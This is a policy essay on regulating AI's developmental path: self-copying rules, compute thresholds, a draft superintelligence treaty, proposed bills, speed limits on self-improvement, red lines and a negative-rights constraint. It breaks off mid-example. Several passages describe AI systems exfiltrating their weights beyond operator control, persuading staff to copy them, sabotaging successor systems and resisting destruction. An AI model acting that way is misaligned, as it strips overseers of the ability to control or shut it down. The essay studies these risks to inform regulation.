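# Can regulation limit how AI develops without dictating what kind of intelligence it becomes?

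## What does it mean to limit AI's path but not its form?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through binding rules on how people build, sell and use it. Much of this regulation deals with particular products and uses, such as facial recognition cameras or software that ranks job applicants. Other proposals deal with the course of AI development as a whole. They aim to prevent AI systems from improving themselves, spreading beyond their operators' reach or acting in the world with little human direction. A government that forbids some ways for AI to develop might also decide what kind of intelligence it becomes. Whether a government can avoid this depends on what its rules refer to and how much they leave open in practice.

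### Path and form

The developmental path, or trajectory, of AI is the sequence of changes by which AI systems acquire new capabilities, autonomy and dispositions. These changes can occur within one system that keeps learning after its release, or across generations, because developers already use AI systems to help build the next ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines what the United States could guarantee about the conduct of its AI, shows why the generations matter. A government's guarantee that a system, n, will not help with some forbidden project achieves little if n may help build a successor, n+1, that will. The paper offers a possible remedy in the form of a recursive condition, under which n works on n+1 only if n+1 will carry the same guarantee. It also concedes that developers struggle to steer even one system reliably and would presumably find many generations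 harder.

An AI's form includes its architecture (how its computing parts connect), its goals, its way of reasoning, its degree of agency (how far it pursues goals through its own actions) and, if it has one, its inner life. Systems already in use differ a great deal. A convolutional neural network in a hospital may only mark likely tumours on scans, passing each image through filters that pick out edges, textures and colours. A transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, learns how much each earlier piece of a text matters to the next, and one such model can draft contracts, write code and discuss a rash. With a browser, a bank login and a standing instruction, that model becomes an agent, which pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. More advanced systems could differ further. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom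 in distinguishing between general systems that answer questions, those that execute commands and those that pursue no goals.

Any limit on AI's path also restricts its form to some extent. A path towards greater autonomy leads to systems with more agency, and a ban on a developmental step such as self-improvement also rules out any designs that people could reach only through that step. The practical question is how many forms a limit still allows.

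One reason to leave AI's form open is that we don't know which designs will prove useful. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recounts how engineers developed transformers for language and were surprised to find that the same architecture handled images. A law that had assigned one architecture to each task would soon have been outdated. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, draw on telecoms to argue that the less certain a technology's future is, the more it matters that standards do not favor one option. People also want different things from AI, and no single design is best for a surgeon, a novelist and a tax office. Early choices also tend to last. Maxwell and Bourreau argue that a standard that incorporates one technology locks it in at the expense of its competitors, and that strong firms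 lobby over which one is chosen. This risk would become more serious if developers learned to fix a system's principles for all later generations, because, as *Demonstrating Restraint* warns, the same technique could lock in principles that someone chose badly or with malice.

### Where a rule can attach

A rule that limits how AI develops needs something an inspector can check. *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (2026), a preprint on the long-run limits of artificial systems, favours judging systems over extended trajectories rather than at single moments, but notes that AI researchers often use the language of development metaphorically, without a way to measure it. Courts can't enforce a limit defined that way, so drafters have to tie it to something more definite, and they have at least seven places to do so.

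| Point | What the rule governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips, data, and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) | A cap on training compute |
| Design | Architecture, components, built-in goals | A ban on systems that rewrite their own code |
| Training | The methods by which developers shape a model | A compulsory safety stage before release |
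| Capability | What the system is able to do | A ceiling on scores in a test of hacking skill |
| Behaviour | How the system conducts itself, in the laboratory or outside | A ban on deceiving its operator |
| Action | A particular act at the moment it would take effect | A doctor's signature before a prescription becomes valid |
| Outcome | Harm that has occurred | Compensation for people the system injures |

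The rules in the upper rows apply to developers before anyone knows what a system will do with its abilities, while those in the lower rows apply only after it does something. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, argues for regulating AI as a technology, starting with research and development. Training gives models abilities that nobody programmed and that sometimes surprise their developers, so a legislature that writes a separate law for each application will tend to act too late. Much current practice falls between these two approaches. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes a focus on the model itself: testing it, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting access to its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds.

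The drafters of any rule must define which systems it covers. Schuett argues that they should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to do so. From European and American legal principles, he derives six requirements for a legal definition. It should exclude cases that need no regulation, include all those that do, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. Existing definitions of AI fail the first three. They cover harmless game-playing programs. Some exclude an autonomous vehicle that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals. Many rely on a comparison with human intelligence, whose own definition is disputed.

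Schuett proposes that policymakers instead define the source of the risk, which could be a technical approach, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward); an application, such as facial recognition; or a capability, such as the power to manipulate physical objects. None meets every requirement. A definition by technical approach is easy to apply but may become obsolete when the approach does. A definition by capability stays relevant longer but covers too much, since an industrial robot and a vending machine both move objects. He therefore recommends combining elements. For example, a rule could cover law enforcement's use of facial recognition based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

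For AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, Schuett expects regulation to focus less on technical approaches and more on capabilities, because nobody knows which approach will get there. One capability he suggests is recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, this definition also covers a chess program that improves by playing against itself, so focusing on capabilities does not by itself prevent over-inclusion. Schuett also thinks the technical approach behind such broadly capable AI will very likely shape its risks, and he would let policymakers treat question-answering and command-executing systems differently if they call for different precautions, so he does not defend leaving AI's form open for its own sake.

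### Design, performance and management

A restaurant kitchen is subject to all three main types of rule. A design rule specifies how people must or must not build something, such as a requirement that the kitchen have a separate basin for washing hands. A performance rule sets a result to reach or avoid and leaves the means open. For example, chilled food must stay below a certain temperature, but the owner can use any kind of refrigerator that keeps it there. A management-based rule requires a firm to plan for and manage its own risks, so the owner must work out where food could become unsafe, write down the checks that will prevent it, and keep records.

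Coglianese and Lazer (2003) observe in *Management-Based Regulation* that scholars have typically framed regulation as a choice between design rules and performance rules, and they argue for a third kind, management-based rules. All three can be applied to AI. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give an example of a design rule that would require developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they rate highly. A performance rule might cap the share of tumours that a scan-reading system misses. A management-based rule would require a developer to identify its model's risks, set up procedures against them, document every change and open all of this to auditors.

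Coglianese and Crum think that only management-based regulation can cope with general-purpose AI. In their view, regulators will never know enough to dictate the design of systems that vary so much in architecture, training and data, and performance rules work only where someone can specify the problem in advance. In their example, a restaurant uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. This seems harmless, and a performance rule for accuracy would suit it, but the rule no longer covers the danger once customers start asking the model about life-threatening allergies. In *Leashes Not Guardrails* (2025), they compare management-based regulation to a leash, design and performance rules to fixed guardrails, and an outright ban on AI to a roadblock.

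A management-based rule, or leash, leaves open much of AI's path as well as its form. A firm can plan diligently, document everything and still take the step that worried the legislature, because the rule sets no fixed boundary. Setting one requires combining the leash with another type of rule.

Performance rules also have a weakness that matters for AI. Maxwell and Bourreau generally prefer them, but grant that firms may have to guess what counts as compliance and that regulators pay more to verify it. They accept that performance rules may be the wrong choice where verification is difficult and the possible harm severe, as with nuclear power plants. The gravest risks of advanced AI plausibly have both features, so the usual argument for leaving the means to the developer is weakest for those risks.

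The boundary between the two types of rule is also less firm than the kitchen example suggests. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, cites a 1988 example from an American court, which said that a performance rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark differs little from a design rule requiring vehicles to have lights. The two rules produce the same cars unless somebody invents another practical way to see in the dark.

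### Forbidding and prescribing

A law that forbids some of the AI systems people could build permits exactly the rest. A legislature that wanted only question-answering systems could order developers to build nothing else, or it could forbid every system that does anything besides answer questions, and the two laws would permit the same machines. In this sense, every prohibition prescribes whatever it leaves permitted. Coglianese and Crum concede in a footnote that all regulation is "prescriptive" in some sense, since it imposes some obligation.

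Forbidding and prescribing still differ in two important ways, one of which is how much they leave open. We cannot measure this by counting designs, because nobody can list the members of D. It is more useful to ask whether the designs still allowed include workable systems of several different kinds.

The other is whether the rule defines F by design or by effect. If F is a list of designs, an engineer who discovers a safe way to build one of them still can't do so lawfully until the legislature changes the list. If F is "every system that does X", a design becomes lawful as soon as someone can build it so that it does not do X. But when nobody knows how to build any member of a whole family of systems without X, a ban on X bans the family, even though the rule doesn't mention it.

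A rule therefore has to face two tests. It is neutral in wording if it names no design, and neutral in effect if it does not favour one in practice. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes hard ceilings on the "agency levels" of AI systems and likens them to emission standards. Such a ceiling mentions no architecture or training method, and it looks like a performance rule. But the degree of agency is part of a system's form, so the ceiling favours tool-like systems over autonomous ones, as intended. Other rules favour a technology without anyone noticing. European radio licences have had to be technology-neutral since 2009, with few exceptions, yet Maxwell and Bourreau point out that the engineers who divide up the spectrum have particular technologies in mind. Birnhack, in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, concludes from European data protection law that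 pure neutrality is largely a myth.

A rule can fail the test of effect for a good reason. If one design causes a harm ten times as often as another, any effective rule against that harm will burden the first design more, as it should. The failure is suspect when the burden depends on something other than the danger, such as what officials found easy to measure. A rule that once passed the test can also fail it later as technology changes. For this reason, the legal scholar Bennett Moses has little faith in drafting technique and calls for institutions that keep treating different technologies fairly as they evolve.

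### Five rules against self-copying

An AI system copies itself without authorisation when it transfers its weights to a computer that its operator does not control. The operator can then no longer be sure of switching it off. The transfer is physically easy. Arbel and colleagues note that Llama 2, a leading model of its day, occupied about 140 gigabytes and took a little over an hour to download at consumer speeds. Lawmakers could try to prevent such copying with a rule at any of several points in the table, and each choice would leave different things unrestricted.

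A design rule could require developers to build every system so that the running model cannot read the file that holds its weights. An inspector could check this from the plans, and developers would still be free to choose the system's goals, how it reasons and most of its abilities. But the rule assumes that an AI consists of a fixed file separate from the program that runs it, which may not be true of later designs. It also wouldn't stop a model from persuading an employee to copy the file.

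A training-compute limit is more indirect because it uses compute, which can be measured, as a proxy for danger. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a set threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. Below the threshold, the limit itself doesn't restrict a system's architecture, goals, agency or ability to copy itself. It would therefore allow a small system that copies itself but prohibit a large one that never would. Although the limit's wording doesn't favour any design, the regime also restricts research that would undermine the threshold, including work on general-purpose capabilities and on distributed training (training spread over many sites), so some designs would never be tested.

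A capability limit would bar developers from releasing any system that copies itself when testers give it the chance, but would let them use any architecture and training method. However, self-copying requires only ordinary system administration skills, such as copying a file, renting a server and starting a program, and a system without them is not much help to a programmer. The limit would therefore exclude many capable agents, including those that would never misuse the ability to copy themselves.

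A behaviour ban allows an AI system to have a skill but forbids its unauthorised use. It is an example of a red line, a use or behaviour that the law forbids whatever its benefits. In principle, developers can still choose any design that reliably complies, though they may find it very hard to show in advance what a system will not do. A ban on copying also needs a careful definition, because a system could still pass on its dispositions by helping to train a successor if the law does not count that as copying.

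Liability for harm lets developers build any system they like, and they owe nothing for a copy that hurts nobody. It applies only after harm occurs, and Coglianese and Crum expect disputes over who should pay: the developer of the model, the supplier of its data, the firm that adapted it or the person who used it.

Openness does not increase steadily from the first of these rules to the last. The capability limit is less open than the design rule, although only the design rule names a component. The capability limit excludes most systems that could do a server administrator's job, while the design rule excludes rather little.

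## Which developmental steps have been proposed for prohibition?

Researchers and legislators want to rule out other steps besides self-copying. Most of the proposals from 2025 and 2026 concern the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. The proposals vary widely in force. A few provide for thresholds, inspectors and prison sentences, while more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter requesting only the means to slow down later.

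In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people endorsed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until most of the public firmly supported building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a prohibition could be written as a treaty.

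### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the draft's fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the draft does not exist, and call their numbers best guesses.

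Under Article I of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, each country promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence by any means. It also promises not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, which covers a lot of work that isn't intended to produce it. The closest precedent they find for banning a weapon before it exists is the international protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids countries to use or transfer such lasers but doesn't stop anyone from testing one or making one by accident. Scher and colleagues want to prevent accidental development too.

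Article II defines superintelligence as AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for this ability, so Article IV limits training compute instead.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| From 10²² FLOP up to the relevant ban | Allowed with advance notice, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
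| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without notice or approval |

Sixteen H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident. The same chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Some developers had already exceeded this upper threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

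Articles V to VII cover chips. Within 120 days, owners would have to place every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared site where inspectors could monitor it. Owners would keep their clusters, and large data centres could stay where they are. Officials would track new chips from the factory onwards. Companies could go on running existing models, including the current versions of ChatGPT, as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips were not being used to train new models. Otherwise, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

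Limits on compute alone would leave developers free to get more out of each calculation, so Article VIII restricts research as well. It covers research into better methods of training general-purpose systems, methods of training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Where officials prohibit a line of research, nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues say the article might later extend beyond machine learning to brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and symbolic AI, because a ban on one approach might push researchers towards another. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal. Officials could also make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

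The other articles set up the institutions and give them powers. Article III creates a council, initially just the United States and China, and a technical body that proposes changes to the thresholds. Articles IX and X provide for interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and up to twenty surprise inspections a year in any one country. Article XI covers disputes, and Article XII permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. The technical body would test the models that countries do train (Article XIII), and the council could amend the text by consensus (Article XIV). Under Article XV, a country could leave after twelve months' notice but would have to give up its large chip clusters.

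### What the compute limits cost

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do. They settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards is too late if it is already dangerous. They compare their thresholds to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison is only partly apt because kilotons measure the force of the explosion itself, while FLOPs measure one ingredient of an AI system, and developers can get very different results from the same amount of compute.

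The proposal would deliberately forbid some development that is probably harmless, because its drafters set the upper threshold below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a margin for error. A company that wanted to train a better general-purpose translator at the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would need an exception. An engineer who found a way to halve the electricity that AI chips use could not pursue it, because efficient chips are easier to hide. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some beneficial AI, that industry would bear heavy costs, and that governments could abuse their surveillance powers.

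Under Article II, training that exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove a developer's intent, which would often be impossible. But if a country let a firm train a weather model that exceeded the limits without permission, it would legally be hosting an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity, and Article XII allows other countries to use force against such attempts.

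The limits could also miss dangerous development. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If the research ban failed to slow this, training that took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 would fall below the threshold for monitoring in a little over four years. A new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies could easily overlook such a project. The draft also counts only calculations that change a model's learned numbers, so someone who got much more out of an old model through better instructions would use none of the allowance.

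Existing models pose the most immediate difficulty. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that companies could keep running the models then in use, because those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They add that once models can do a substantial part of AI research themselves, governments would have to control what models do as well as how developers train them, which would be much more intrusive. Models are now much closer to that point. By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, according to the company's own figures. If a treaty took effect today and stopped only new training, those systems would stay in use and could search for the methods that Article VIII prohibits.

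Whether prohibition justifies the loss of useful research depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand would find the loss much harder to accept.

### Banning the capability itself

Two American legislators have tried to name the dangerous capability in law. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom has the same aim. The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence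 Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

The sponsors' summary of the bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. An assistant that wrote, programmed and did accounts as well as a competent office worker might already qualify. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, and the same assistant would be legal under that wording. Both descriptions also include any system able to disempower humanity.

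Under a capability ban, a developer also has to decide whether to start training before anyone knows what the system will be able to do, which is the problem that led Scher and colleagues to use compute. The sponsors seem to expect some mistakes, since the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. By then, however, the system might be able to resist. The bill does use compute for the temporary pause. The Standard reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's upper threshold, and that the head of the department would adjust the figure every year.

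Both bills went to committee. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Bans and speed limits on self-improvement

Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about how recursive self-improvement would turn out. Ord uses the term broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), to include an AI that improves its own files, one that builds an entirely new system, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Banning everything in this definition would affect a lot of ordinary work, because AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them.

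The danger is that each gain could speed up the next. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research. Each improvement would add to the supply of research labour, but further improvements would become harder to find. They compare the two effects using the returns to research effort, r. Progress gradually fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

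Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited, and that shortages of computing power or the length of training runs could slow progress.

This makes the prohibited step hard to define. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that self-amplifying progress begins when the research system crosses a stability boundary, rather than when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. That system can include human researchers, laboratories and computers as well as the AI. Two companies could therefore run the same model and be on different sides of the boundary, so an inspector could not tell which side a company was on by testing the model. To estimate r, officials would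 need to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour, and most of that information is private.

The bans proposed so far use simpler terms. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relays a CNBC report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. The Sanders and Casar bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would allow self-improvement with permission. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes it as saying, "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." A company could comply by having a manager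 approve each round of improvement, however fast the rounds came.

Other proposals would let self-improvement continue more slowly. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation that includes what he called a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Casar replied that only a ban would be enough.

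A fixed waiting period has more effect as development speeds up. Large training runs can now take three months or more, so a 90-day wait might roughly double the time between generations. If AI cut training runs to two weeks, the same wait would make the time between generations about seven times as long. However, Chan and colleagues point out that developers can improve one model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. Developers could easily avoid a law that started the waiting period only when they announced a "new model."

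Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They also propose mandatory reporting and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. None of these measures would ban self-improvement altogether. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse such powers to hold back every company except one it favours.

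The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,224 people who work at the leading AI companies, asks for less than any of these. It states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories call for neither a stop nor a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the request, also describes it as preparation for future coordination. Citing the letter as a call to slow AI down now, or to ban recursive self-improvement, overstates it.

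### When one system builds the next

Unlike a ban, a speed limit still lets AI systems help build their successors. It therefore faces the succession problem from *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is that a restriction on one system has to carry over to the systems it helps to build. The paper is about promises to rival states, but a domestic law against self-copying would face the same difficulty.

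The paper's remedy is to let a system work on a successor only if the successor will carry the same guarantee. Showing that this works resembles a proof by induction. Someone must show that the original system obeys the limit, and then that every system passes on both the limit and the duty to pass it on. If one handover fails, every later generation may be free of the limit. If each handover independently had a 99% chance of success, the chance that the limit was still in place would fall to one half after 69 handovers. That might take decades at the old pace of development, but much less time if AI built each new system within weeks.

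Failures may also be deliberate. Chan and colleagues warn that an AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals could "poison" the development of its successors. As people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to notice the sabotage. A waiting period gives inspectors time to check each handover, but it doesn't help much if they have no reliable test.

The people who keep the limit in force can change too. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes two ways a government's promise can weaken. If AI makes a country far more powerful or far richer, the consequences that once deterred it from breaking its word may come to seem trivial. Its leaders may also be replaced, or want different things as their power grows. Penalties for companies could weaken in the same way as the first, since a fine that deters a developer today might be a minor expense for one that had automated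 most of the economy.

Success would bring back the danger of locking in bad principles along with good limits. Lawmakers can't fully avoid this by allowing later changes, because whoever gains control of the procedure for making them could remove the good limits. They can reduce the risk by making fewer things permanent. A permanent rule against unauthorised copying would constrain later generations much less than a permanent and complete set of goals.

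The draft treaty puts its limits in institutions that people can reform rather than in the AI systems themselves. A conference would review the agreement every three years, and the technical body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. But the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could keep a mistaken threshold in place.

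### What remains open about form

The treaty would restrict AI's form more than its stated purpose suggests. Its compute thresholds apply to any design, but above 10²² FLOP developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Someone who invented an architecture that was easier to control than a transformer would need officials to add it to the list before training it at scale. If the architecture also made general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, Article VIII could stop the research altogether. General-purpose systems would therefore stay close to their 2025 forms, while designers of narrow systems for medicine or driving would have more freedom. Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence until people can build it safely, whereas Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also sets out what kind of AI people should build instead.

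The Sanders and Casar bill names no architecture. Developers could eventually build systems below its ceiling with any goals or way of reasoning that met the new department's rules. The bill permanently bans systems above the ceiling, so even a design that scientists had shown to be safe would remain illegal until Congress changed the law. The Future of Life Institute's statement and the treaty, by contrast, both provide for an end to the prohibition. According to The Standard, developers could not modify or fine-tune covered systems during the bill's pause. Read literally, that rule would prevent them from repairing a dangerous fault.

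The scope of Khanna's ban would depend on what counts as self-improvement. A narrow definition would forbid systems that rewrite themselves but let engineers build almost anything else. A broad one could forbid any system that learns from experience after its release, which would rule out a whole family of designs.

Among the binding proposals, speed limits leave the most room for different kinds of AI. A waiting period excludes no design, although testers with the power to block a model may find it easier to approve a familiar one. *Pacing the Frontier* does not yet rule out any kind of AI. Which kinds it would hold back would depend on the tools governments went on to build, since a system that tracks chips would restrict different kinds from one that tests what models can do.

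## Can forbidden behaviours be defined for every kind of AI?

A ban on a developmental step has to identify the dangerous step before anyone takes it, which is why Scher and colleagues settled for counting calculations. Lawmakers could instead forbid certain conduct and let developers build what they like. A law against breaking into computers can apply to a transformer, a robot or a design nobody has invented yet, because it defines the act without specifying what kind of system commits it. Whether this works for AI depends on how precisely lawmakers can describe the conduct and what developers would have to change to comply.

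### Uses and behaviours

Red lines can forbid uses, which are things people may not do with AI, or behaviours, which are things the system must not do, whatever its user wants. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of the Forum's council on the future of AI in March 2025, uses surveillance to explain the difference. European law restricts how people may use AI to watch others on video. A ban on behaviour would also stop an AI agent from spying through a webcam without being told to, even if spying helped it carry out a legitimate request.

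Bans on use and bans on behaviour need different enforcement. A court can punish someone who misuses AI, and the threat of punishment deters others. A court cannot fine or imprison a program, so a ban on its behaviour is a duty on the company that builds or runs it. The council therefore expects bans on use to work mostly through penalties afterwards, while bans on behaviour may also need licensing, certification or design requirements beforehand. A rule that describes only behaviour can thus become a design rule when officials enforce it.

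### Nine candidate red lines

The council listed nine behaviours that a red line might forbid, without recommending that any of them become law. It also set out three criteria for a good red line. The first is clarity, meaning people can define and measure the behaviour. The second is obvious unacceptability, meaning a violation does severe harm and nearly everyone would condemn it. The third is universality, meaning the line is the same across contexts, countries and times.

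The council concedes that three of its candidates don't fully meet these criteria. The others have difficulties too, although some are easier to fix.

| Forbidden behaviour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Copying itself | Clarity: cloud services start new copies of a model all day, so the rule must pick out the copies that nobody approved |
| Breaking into computers | Few, since the owner's permission separates a security test from a crime |
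| Advising on weapons of mass destruction | Clarity (conceded by the council) |
| Physically attacking people | Universality: the council allows a possible exception for lawful military use |
| Impersonating a human | Obvious unacceptability: the harm ranges from serious fraud to a prank |
| Defaming real people | Clarity and universality (conceded) |
| Unauthorised surveillance | Clarity: whether monitoring is "improper" depends on the setting |
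| Disclosing private information | Universality: countries disagree about what is private |
| Discriminating | Universality (conceded) |

Advice on weapons is the most worrying failure because it could cause the most harm. How effective the advice is depends on the recipient's intent and background knowledge. An explanation of how a nerve agent affects the body helps a medical student treat poisoning but adds nothing to what an experienced chemist knows. A tip about purifying a chemical might be useless to the student but give the chemist the one thing they lacked. In each case the system is answering a question, so a definition based only on its behaviour would either forbid a lot of medical advice or permit some help with weapons.

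The bans on break-ins and unauthorised copying are the easiest to define for every kind of AI, because both depend on whether an identifiable person gave permission. A court can find that out without knowing how the AI works.

In Policy Options, Mark Robbins argues for starting with a "negative list" of this kind. He argues that firm public disapproval is a better guide for lawmakers than tepid approval because it is easier to measure and less likely to change. However, a list covers only the harms its drafters thought of, and a more capable system may cause others.

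### Negative rights as a general limit

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes a limit general enough to cover unforeseen harms. It is based on negative rights, which are rights not to be interfered with, such as the right not to be killed. Governments would remain responsible for positive rights, such as a right to education, since it makes little sense to require every AI system to provide schooling.

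An international convention would list the protected rights, starting with those that nearly every country already protects, including life, property, security of the person and freedom from torture. Governments could agree on the list while disagreeing about its religious or philosophical basis. Bajgar and Horenovsky think that even governments with poor human rights records would object to machines that violated rights on their own initiative. Their proposal excludes military systems.

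The rights would constrain every system, whatever its goal. A robot instructed to keep a house clean could achieve that by removing the people who live there. The constraint rules out that plan but doesn't specify how the robot should clean, or whether it should clean at all. Developers could therefore build systems with very different goals within the same limits, and simple systems that could never violate anyone's rights would comply automatically.

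A phrase like "the right to property" is too abstract for a machine to apply, so the proposal relies on the courts and expert commissions that interpret the convention. Behaviour complies with the convention if, and only if, they would judge that it does. They would consider which rights are relevant, whether the behaviour interferes with them and whether the law permits the interference. Most rights have limits. For example, a court may have to weigh one person's privacy against another's freedom of speech. The right not to be tortured is a rare exception that nothing can outweigh.

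Judges can't rule on every action in advance, so developers would train a model to predict their rulings. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The AI system drafts a plan and passes it to the prediction model, together with a description of the situation.
2. The model estimates how likely the plan is to violate someone's rights and how serious the violation would be. A risk of cutting off a finger counts for less than an equal risk of death.
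3. The system discards any plan whose risk is above a set limit. The limit is extremely low but not zero, because almost every action carries some risk and a limit of zero would paralyse the system.
4. The system subtracts a penalty from the value of each remaining plan, in proportion to its risk, and chooses the plan with the highest result.
5. If the system is still unsure whether a plan is permissible, it chooses a safer one, asks a human or, where this is safe, does nothing.

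The model would learn from human feedback, statutes, legal commentary and past cases, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Almost all of those cases concern people, companies or governments, so private firms would also have to supply examples involving machines. Bajgar and Horenovsky briefly tried GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They described a recommender system that shows people conspiracy videos because believers click more predictably, and GPT-3 identified a violation of freedom of thought. They don't claim it could do this reliably. Recognising a violation in a written description is also easier than foreseeing an action's consequences.

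The penalty has to be large enough that no reward can make a forbidden risk worthwhile. If R is the most that a system can gain from its task, and t is the highest chance of a violation that the law allows, a penalty of R/t is large enough. A plan with a violation chance of t then has an expected penalty of t × R/t = R, which cancels out even the largest possible gain. Bajgar and Horenovsky instead divide R by the required probability that the system respects the right. This appears to be a slip, because if that probability were 0.999, the penalty would be barely larger than R, and a system could still gain from a plan that had an even chance of killing someone.

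### An illustration with three plans

In a hypothetical example, a city asks an AI agent to replace its old gas pipes. The agent can gain at most 100 points, and the chance that it commits a violation by injuring a resident must not exceed 0.001. The penalty for a violation is therefore 100 ÷ 0.001 = 100,000 points.

| Plan | Value | Predicted chance of a violation | Expected penalty | Value after penalty |
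|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the pipes with the gas on | 100 | 0.004 | 400 | Ruled out |
| Close one street at a time | 80 | 0.0005 | 50 | 30 |
| Turn off the whole district overnight | 60 | 0.0001 | 10 | 50 |

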